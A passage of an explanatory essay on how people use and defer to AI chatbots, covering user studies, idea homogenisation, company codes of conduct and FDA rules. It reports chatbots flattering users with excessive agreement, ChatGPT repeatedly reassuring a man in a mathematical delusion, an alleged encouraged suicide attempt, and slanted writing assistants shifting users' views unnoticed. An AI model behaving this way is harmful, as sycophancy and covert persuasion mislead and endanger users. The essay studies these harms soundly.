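People also seem to confide more as they get used to a chatbot. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in a separate paper also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, analysed 202,590 conversations donated by the same 1,252 users as in their health study. Between the first three and last three active months of 449 users, the share of conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points. The classifier often gave this label to ordinary requests, so the true share is lower than the measured one.

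One of the researchers read 400 of these conversations and found that nearly all also contained a request. For example, a user in India described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap was acceptable there. The user probably wanted a verdict more than a list of possibilities.

### How often people question a reply

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied what people write immediately after an LLM's reply. They used ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared chats, for conversations with four products, and WildChat for ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to share. An LLM labelled 489,283 pairs of replies and follow-up messages. In 368,644 of them, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation.

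Users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the reply, in 28.7% of those cases (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat). In the rest, they continued without visible doubt.

That doesn't mean they over-relied on 71% of replies, since many replies were presumably right and some users may have checked them elsewhere. People who read a reply and left are missing from the data, and those who share their conversations may not be typical. The label also fits brainstorming badly. Someone who silently rejects four slogans and asks for more like the fifth has judged the output carefully, but would probably count as accepting it.

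Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned at least 71% of replies. These sceptical conversations made up 14.0% of those that began with technical help, 12.4% of those seeking information and only 5.2% of those about writing. Faulty code is usually easier to notice than a paragraph whose slant differs slightly from the one the writer intended.

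The replies often sounded better sourced than they were. Biswas and Lin's software detected phrases invoking research, experts or reports in 31.9% of replies, or about 21% after correcting for false positives. Only 1.33% contained a web address, although the records may have lost some links. An LLM can therefore sound like an authority even if the rest of the product presents it as a collaborator.

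### When people hand over their judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, looked for more extreme deference in the company's own product. It examined "disempowerment", defined as a person coming to hold false beliefs, making value judgements that aren't their own or acting against their values. The study covered 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest. The ratings were within one severity level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

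Because transcripts rarely show what happened next, the team mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Anthropic published these approximate rates:

| Pattern in the conversation | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude could distort the user's beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| User delegates value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| User delegates personal decisions or actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
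| User treats Claude as an authority | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Open submission to Claude was rare. Most people flagged for treating it as an authority cast it as an expert or mentor, while some called it "Master" or used religious titles. Severe cases outnumbered moderate ones, perhaps partly because the classifier made mistakes. It wrongly flagged people who were ordering Claude around and computer code containing the comment "Problem solved, my master".

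But people can defer without saying so. The row on decisions and actions is probably a better guide, because it covers users who kept asking what to do or say. In the most common pattern, Claude wrote a complete message to a partner or relative, or a step-by-step plan, and the user accepted it with a word like "perfect". Users rarely pushed back. Anthropic concludes that they gave up their judgement voluntarily and were not passively manipulated, with Claude "obliging rather than redirecting".

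About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software. The more someone treated Claude as an authority, the more often the conversation showed signs of actual harm. This is only a correlation, and people in distress may be more likely both to defer and to come to harm.

Signs of actual harm appeared as distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and as actions in 0.018%, such as a user sending a message that Claude had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me". These figures are probably underestimates, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went badly.

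So most users don't surrender their judgement, but a noticeable minority ask an AI to decide personal matters for them. Making the product an idea generator would not stop them from asking. It might change the answers they get, for example by offering three possible messages to a partner instead of one, but these records don't show whether they would then choose carefully or just send the first.

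### Ideas that grow alike

People who treat AI output only as suggestions may still end up with ideas similar to other users'. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write very short stories. Some wrote without help, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and others could request up to five. Readers found the stories by people with access to AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the least creative writers gained most. But those stories also resembled one another more than the stories written without AI did.

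Later experiments found similar effects in other tasks. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, by Padmakumar and He, people wrote argumentative essays alone, with a basic LLM, or with an LLM trained on human feedback. Only the LLM trained on human feedback made the essays significantly more alike. In another, each person using ChatGPT came up with more ideas, but the ideas varied less across the group.

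Researchers propose two explanations, which could both be true: an LLM gives similar suggestions to different users, and people anchor on whatever they see first. Maier and colleagues, whose participants invented new uses for car features, call this anchoring "fixation" and note that it also happens when people brainstorm together. Fixation would fit the conversations they read, in which many people added only minor details to the LLM's suggestions.

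There is good evidence that LLMs offer a narrow range of ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) gave LLMs the background that preceded real scientific papers and compared their proposals with what the scientists had done. The LLMs' proposals clustered around combining existing work, while the scientists' ideas ranged much more widely. This held across model families and fields. Switching to another company's chatbot may not help much, because *IDEAFix* (2026) found that models from different companies converge on similar ideas. Better prompts made individual ideas more novel but did not remove the convergence.

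Prompts can widen the range of ideas LLMs produce, though. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) had LLMs answer as various invented people. With ordinary personas, the ideas covered an average of 24.35 distinct categories, compared with 18.76 for the default LLM. Personas of famously creative people did slightly worse than ordinary ones, at 22.98. People's first ideas were much more varied than the default LLM's.

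The stage at which people use AI also matters. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that having AI polish people's explanations of their own metaphors made the wording more uniform but preserved the variety of the ideas. Collections of metaphors written in English by LLMs imitating people were less varied than any of the human collections. The paper therefore recommends that people supply the ideas and use AI to improve the expression, which is nearly the opposite of using AI to generate ideas.

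Whether sameness is harmful depends on what the ideas are for. It does no harm if a thousand families cook the same dinner, but it can reduce the chance that any of several research teams finds an idea that works. Suppose ten teams each try one idea, and each idea has a 10% chance of working. If the ideas are all different and succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If an AI raises each idea's chance to 15%, but the teams settle on only three distinct ideas between them, each team is more likely to succeed, but the chance that at least one does falls to 39% (1 − 0.85³). The teams would need at least seven distinct ideas to do better than they did without the AI.

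No individual team would notice the loss, and none has much reason to give up its own gain. Research and product design are therefore more exposed to the loss than private writing. Using AI in those fields could still be a net benefit if it improved the ideas enough or let each team try more of them.

### Opinions that shift during writing

A writing assistant is a small-scale idea generator, because it suggests a few words and the writer decides whether to keep them. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had help from an LLM set up to favour one side. Its suggestions changed the opinions people expressed in their posts, and a survey afterwards found that their own views had moved in the same direction.

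Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, with two preregistered experiments and 2,582 participants. People's attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most did not realize that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect. The arguments in the suggestions did not fully explain the shift.

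The act of writing is therefore probably part of the explanation. People who read an argument know that it belongs to someone else and can resist it, but those who accept half a sentence and finish it may come to regard the whole thought as their own. If so, leaving the final choice to users protects them less than it seems to, because making the choice is part of what influences them. Users would also find this harm hard to report, since they would have to remember what they thought before.

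These experiments show that a deliberately slanted assistant can shift users' attitudes, but they don't show how commercial products usually affect users. A more balanced model might shift different users in different directions, or hardly at all. The researchers also measured attitudes soon after the writing, so the shift may fade. Changing one's mind isn't a harm in itself, because a suggestion may contain a good argument that the writer had missed. The worry is greater when one company's model helps millions of people write about the same election, because even a small slant could then add up.

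### Speculation that feeds delusion

Long conversations about a speculative idea can go wrong more dramatically. *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (Hill and Freedman, 2025), a New York Times article, describes what happened to Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, after he asked ChatGPT to explain pi. Over the next three weeks, he talked to it for about 300 hours and came to believe he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him.

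Brooks began to doubt the theory after he described it to Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly not real. The reporters then gave Gemini and Claude parts of his conversation with ChatGPT to continue, and both encouraged him much as ChatGPT had. This suggests that the accumulated conversation was part of the problem. An LLM writes a plausible continuation of the text so far, and after hundreds of pages of two collaborators celebrating a discovery, more celebration is plausible.

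A man with bipolar disorder makes a more serious allegation in a lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in San Francisco. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports his claim that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking and behaviour. According to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, he says he shared intense delusions with ChatGPT and that, because it lacked safeguards, it deepened them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. These are allegations, and bipolar disorder can cause delusions without any chatbot, so a court would have to decide what, if anything, ChatGPT contributed.

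Anthropic's records contain the same pattern on a larger scale. Sharma, McCain and colleagues examined about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs. Most often Claude agreed too readily, with words like "CONFIRMED", and the user built on each confirmation. Claude seldom invented falsehoods outright. In most of these conversations the potential for distortion grew over time, and the user rarely tested the belief against reality. People who had apparently acted on false beliefs still tended to rate the conversations favourably, so user ratings would not reveal the problem.

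Using AI for ideas may increase the opportunity for this. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that conversations about ideas, advice and personal reflection ran longer than those with a single output, such as translations, which averaged 1.35 turns. Brainstorming conventions could also add to the problem. Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularized brainstorming, told groups to hold back criticism while they gathered ideas. That is sensible when colleagues will criticize the ideas later, but a person alone with a chatbot may never get around to criticizing them.

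Nobody knows how often such conversations cause a delusion rather than reflect one the user already had. Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in only 1 in 1,300 Claude conversations, and most of those probably ended without lasting damage. Anthropic says that excessive agreement has become less common with each generation of its models. Yet moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users chose to rate. The company can't explain the rise, which may only reflect a change in who sends feedback.

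### What the role exchanges

Answer engines can also cause these three harms. If an answer engine gave everyone the same slogan, the results would vary even less than if an idea generator gave everyone the same five. An answer engine could also slant opinions, and ChatGPT was arguably acting as an authority when it told Brooks that his mathematics was sound. So an idea generator probably doesn't cause much more of these harms than an answer engine does. But it doesn't remove them either, and the reassuring thought that the user is in charge may make them harder to notice.

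When a company moves people from asking AI for answers to asking it for ideas, it replaces some errors that users could catch with influences they mostly can't notice. A person can look up a voting deadline or check whether a precedent exists, but they can't look up the story they would have written alone, or the opinion they would have held if the assistant had suggested different words.

For most people that is probably a good trade, because a less original story does far less harm than a wrong dose of medicine. It is worse for groups that depend on variety, and possibly dangerous for someone losing touch with reality. When Brooks asked whether his discovery was real, he needed a direct answer that it was not, and more ideas would not have helped him.

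## What developers can choose

Microsoft presents its consumer chatbot, Copilot, to users in conflicting ways. In the terms of use that took effect on 24 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) welcomes people to "your personal AI companion" and later states that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only". It tells them not to rely on Copilot for important advice, and to use their own judgement and check its information before they act. But in November 2026, Microsoft was inviting people to sign in to Copilot for "trusted information" and "grounded answers that help you make informed decisions", on a page that also offered help with brainstorming.

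Microsoft has confirmed that the entertainment clause needs updating, according to ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'*. Microsoft said in its summary of the changes to its general services agreement that took effect on 30 September 2026 that it had clarified which versions of Copilot the agreement covers. It did not mention the clause, which is in Copilot's separate terms. Users may also struggle to tell which terms apply to them. The 2025 terms cover Copilot's own website but generally exclude Microsoft 365 Copilot, and by November 2026 many of that site's links led to Microsoft 365.

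Microsoft gives its designers different advice again, asking them in its *Responsible AI* guidance to "support user judgment and reduce blind trust" and to avoid overpromising. A product that promises "trusted information" follows neither recommendation.

### What companies want their models to do

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document on how their models should behave. The newest is Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a 37-page draft released on 14 September 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Its main aim is that "humans must retain meaningful control over AI" (quoted in Tilo, 2026, *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*).

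Most of that control is over what the AI does rather than how much people believe it, since someone who can switch a chatbot off at any moment can still believe everything it writes. Hennis (2026) explains in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* that models must never resist shutdown and must stop autonomous work at an agreed point. They must also keep their reasoning visible, according to Gibson (2026) in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*.

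The draft bears on role framing where it says that AI "should not be designed to be a person", which fits badly with calling Copilot a companion. But Hennis points out that the code covers only Microsoft's own MAI models, not other companies' models that Microsoft hosts, and that it doesn't change any contract terms. Microsoft is not yet training models on the code and plans to use a revised version from 2027. When a business builds on an MAI model, the code also ranks the business's policies above its users' preferences. A bank could presumably limit its chatbot to listing options even when a customer asks for a recommendation.

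OpenAI has separate rules for its customers and its models. Its usage policies of October 2025 forbid using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Some people took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering medical questions, but OpenAI replied that the model's behaviour had not changed.

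OpenAI sets out the rules for its models in its Model Spec. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version included "Provide information without giving regulated advice" and a guideline to express uncertainty. The October version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), describes users making "their own informed decisions". OpenAI also ranks responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. It therefore treats unnecessary doubt as a flaw, though a less serious one than misplaced confidence.

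"Autonomy" can mean something else in these documents. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, OpenAI says it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom" when explaining why its models follow instructions instead of deciding for themselves what is good for society. That has little to do with whether a user should get one diagnosis or three.

In *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic takes a different approach to professional advice, favouring frank advice that fits the person's situation over defensive caution. It asks Claude to respect people's decisions about their own lives and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic also accepts reliance that people would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who just wants working code doesn't have to be taught how to write it. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour "might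 not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

A chatbot that followed OpenAI's 2025 rule closely would tell the person with numb fingers which nerves serve those fingers and how a problem at the elbow differs from one in the neck. One that followed Anthropic's constitution would more readily name the elbow as the most likely cause in this person's case, and say how sure it was and what to do next. In practice the two replies might be hard to tell apart. Neither company has published evidence on which kind of reply leaves users better off.

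### Lists and single recommendations in US law

American medical device rules distinguish options from recommendations more sharply than any of these companies has. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that helps health professionals make decisions from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that professionals can review the basis for the software's recommendations themselves, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Another is that the software doesn't analyse medical images.

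The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) read this exemption narrowly in its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software. A program that gave a doctor a list of treatment options could qualify, but one that gave a single specific recommendation could not. The FDA considered automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions, more likely with a single answer than with a list. It also excluded software for time-critical decisions, since a doctor in a hurry has less time to examine the reasoning.

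This gave developers an incentive to list inferior options. If only one drug suited a patient, a program that recommended it alone could count as a medical device, but adding two worse drugs might avoid that. The FDA removed much of that incentive when it revised the guidance in January 2026. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. Where several treatments are reasonable, the FDA still expects a list.

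The experiments on lists of options only partly support the FDA's premise. In some of them, lists reduced over-reliance, but people also missed more correct answers. The 2022 rule did not consider how often the software was right.

The exemption covers only software for health professionals, so a chatbot for patients can't qualify by listing more options. Regulators decide whether such a chatbot is a medical device largely by its intended use, which they judge partly from the company's advertising. A company therefore has a legal reason to describe a health chatbot modestly, regardless of what the chatbot writes.

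Several states have passed laws against presenting AI as a licensed professional. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars AI products and their advertising from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed health professional is giving the advice. In 2025, Nevada prohibited companies from claiming that an AI can provide professional mental health care. Illinois went further that August and banned AI therapy, though it lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative work.

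The laws in California and Nevada mainly target false credentials, which are the crudest way to claim authority. A chatbot could call itself an AI in every reply and still tell people with complete confidence what is wrong with them.

### When options beat a recommendation

Whether a list serves users better than a recommendation depends on how accurate the AI is and how people respond to each format. Let *a* be the share of questions that the AI gets right. The user's overall error rate is then

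error rate = (1 − *a*) × over-reliance + *a* × under-reliance

Here over-reliance is a share of the AI's wrong answers, and under-reliance a share of its right ones.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that showing options instead of a recommendation lowers over-reliance by 0.20 and raises under-reliance by 0.05. If *a* is the share of questions the AI gets right, options prevent 0.20 × (1 − *a*) errors per question and cause 0.05 × *a*. These are equal when *a* is 0.80, so showing options leads to fewer errors only if the AI is right less than 80% of the time.

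That treats all errors as equally bad. If following a wrong answer does five times as much harm as missing a correct one, the errors that options prevent count five times as much. The break-even accuracy is then about 0.95, the solution to 5 × 0.20 × (1 − *a*) = 0.05 × *a*.

The invented changes are close to those in Le and colleagues' house-price experiment, where the break-even point was about 0.75. The break-even point would rise to 0.94 if following a wrong answer did five times as much harm.

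As the AI improves, options make sense only for increasingly serious mistakes. With the same invented changes in reliance, this is how much worse a followed error must be before options are the better choice:

| AI accuracy | Cost of following a wrong answer, relative to missing a correct one |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1 time |
| 90% | 2.25 times |
| 95% | 4.75 times |
| 99% | about 25 times |
| 99.9% | about 250 times |

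The table is based on the assumption that people's reactions stay the same as the model improves, but they may change. Users who rarely see a mistake may stop reading past the first option, and the mistakes that remain may be more plausible than the old ones. Either change would make options less protective. But a better model might write better lists, so that the second option is more often right when the first is wrong.

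The better choice also depends on reading time. At 95% accuracy and a cost ratio of five, the benefit of options is worth only one missed correct answer in every 400 questions. If the burden of extra reading outweighs this benefit, the recommendation is better.

Overall accuracy can also hide large differences between questions. Suppose a chatbot answers 99% of 900 easy questions and 59% of 100 hard ones correctly, or 95% overall. If all errors are equally serious, offering options on every question would cause about 38 extra mistakes, while offering them only on the hard questions would prevent about five. The developer therefore gains much more from knowing which questions are hard than from picking the right role for the whole product.

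### Who should do the judging

The best argument for leaving judgement to users is that they may know relevant facts the AI doesn't. A chatbot's explanation for numb fingers can be right for most people but wrong for someone who fell off a ladder last week and didn't think to mention it. If the reply also lists a neck problem as a possible cause and gives the reasons to suspect one, that person may make the connection. The developer can't do this for them, because it knows roughly how many answers are wrong but not which ones.

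Some decisions also have no correct answer. Whether to accept a treatment that would prolong life but make it miserable depends on what the patient values. Even on factual questions, a single model may answer millions of people, so one flaw can mislead far more people than any one doctor could. People who only receive conclusions may also lose the ability to check them and come to depend on a company whose interests differ from theirs. Copilot, for instance, may include advertising, according to its terms.

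Supporters of direct answers can accept most of this and still object that a list leaves the hardest step, choosing among the possibilities, to the person least able to do it. People ask about numb fingers because they don't know how to tell one trapped nerve from another. In the study by Bean and colleagues, participants chose among the LLMs' suggestions only slightly better than at random. A good doctor who is fairly sure of the cause names it, and a patient given three possibilities instead might reasonably feel poorly served.

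A company can also use a list to shift blame. If the AI clearly favoured one option but presented three as equals, the company can say that the user chose the wrong one. Respecting users' autonomy includes respecting their decision to delegate, as people do with accountants and mechanics. Users who reject an answer also have to look for another one elsewhere. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time and the same people would find the right answer 70% of the time by searching the web, a format that leads 100 of them to search instead will leave about 20 more with a wrong answer.

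Much of this disagreement is about how well users can judge, which a developer can measure. Developers can check whether people who see the options make better decisions than they would by always accepting the AI's first choice. If they do, their judgement is helping and the product should let them use it, but if they do worse, seeing the options is leading them to wrong answers. On invented medical cases, both members of the public and doctors did worse with an LLM than leading LLMs did alone. That favours direct answers for medical facts, although those cases gave the model or the user all the relevant details in writing, and real patients know things about themselves that no scenario contains.

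The test doesn't work for decisions that depend on values, because they have no right answer to score. The case for leaving those decisions to the user is much stronger, and a more accurate model doesn't weaken it.

A reply can also recommend one answer and say what would change it. The chatbot could write that the elbow is the most likely cause, that neck pain or a recent fall would point to the neck instead, and that the user should call an ambulance if their face or arm suddenly becomes weak. This is hardly longer than a plain recommendation, and the user only has to recall a fact rather than weigh up diagnoses. It seems the best default for many questions about symptoms, though no experiment described so far has compared it with a list.

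### Practical choices and how to test them

If a developer offers options, it should test them against a single answer from the same model. Some users, chosen at random, would see only the model's first choice, and others would see it with two alternatives. A day later, the product could ask both groups what they decided. It may also be worth including arguments on both sides. Passi and colleagues describe an experiment by Si and colleagues in which explanations for and against a claim raised people's accuracy by about 20% when a one-sided explanation was wrong. But people also found explanations that contained fabrications convincing, so the developer has to check the arguments as well as the answers.

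Sources take up little of the screen, but the developer must keep checking that they support the claims. Sources help most when checking them takes less work than answering the question. Passi and colleagues borrow an example from Fok and Weld in which an AI says whether there is a way through a maze. If it only says yes, the user must solve the maze to check, but if it draws the path, the user can check it at a glance. A chatbot that gives a voting deadline could similarly quote the line from the election office's page. How often people accept wrong answers would be a better measure of success than clicks, because a quoted line saves people from having to click.

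Passi and colleagues also describe an experiment by Goyal and colleagues in which people agreed with 47% of an AI's wrong answers when they saw background information with them and 61% when they didn't. The information made people more confident even when it was wrong, so developers should measure users' confidence too.

Answering a question takes the user an extra turn, and some people will leave instead. A chatbot should therefore ask only when the reply could change its advice. The developer can check this before launch by giving the model each likely reply and comparing the advice. If the advice is the same whether or not the person has neck pain, the chatbot doesn't need to ask about it. After launch, the developer should watch for people checking a plan less carefully after the chatbot has asked about their preferences, a problem that Zheng and colleagues found.

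Abstention means declining to answer when the AI is likely to be wrong. Suppose an AI would get 50 of 1,000 questions wrong, and it declines 60 questions, including 30 of those 50. Only 20 of its remaining 940 answers are wrong, so its error rate falls from 5% to 2.1%. But users also lose 30 correct answers, one for each error avoided. This tradeoff is worthwhile if they can ask a professional instead, but not if they would otherwise guess. To check whether the AI is declining the right questions, the developer can keep the withheld answers and have experts mark a sample. If those answers are wrong no more often than the rest, abstention is not lowering the error rate.

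To target warnings, developers must find each model's weaknesses and flag problems in a way that users can act on. In a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, reported by Passi and colleagues, highlighting the parts of AI-written code that the model had given a low probability was no better than highlighting nothing. When the highlights instead marked the parts programmers were likely to need to edit, people finished faster and their code passed more tests. Developers can also have the AI criticize its own work. In an experiment by Saunders and colleagues, AI critiques helped people find 50% more mistakes in AI-written summaries.

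To test a warning in a live product, a developer should randomly leave it off some of the answers that qualify for it and see whether people check the answers with the warning more. The developer should also compare how often answers that don't qualify are checked by users who see warnings elsewhere and by users who never see any, because the first group may treat the absence of a warning as a guarantee.

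The calculations for easy and hard questions support choosing the product's role by topic. The product could state opening hours, give options for a gift, recommend a likely diagnosis with the facts that would change it, and give a firm instruction in an emergency. The main risk is misclassification, because the stakes can change during a conversation. Someone may begin by asking for recipes and mention halfway through that they have kidney disease. The developer can test for this by replaying long conversations, with users' consent, and checking whether the product changed its role when the stakes changed. The developer also needs accuracy figures for each topic, since an average would hide the differences that make this approach worthwhile.

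All of these tests need many conversations. Researchers can plant errors in a laboratory study, but a company shouldn't deliberately give real users false medical advice, so it has to find mistakes its model already makes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 60% to 50%, a developer would need about 390 wrong answers in each group. That requires about 7,800 conversations per group if the AI is right 95% of the time, and 39,000 if it is right 99% of the time. A large company could collect that many in a day, although identifying the wrong answers would take much longer. A small company could pool results over several months or test on a topic where errors are common.

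Developers may prefer to measure satisfaction because it is cheaper, but satisfaction can be misleading, as it was with Zheng and colleagues' clarifying questions. The user's final decision is harder to observe, but some products record it. The developer of a coding assistant can check whether a bug the assistant introduced reached the finished program, and a travel service can check which flight the customer booked. Products like these are good places to start. Developers should repeat the test after each major change of model, because a format that helped users when the model was 85% accurate may leave them with fewer correct answers when it is 97% accurate.
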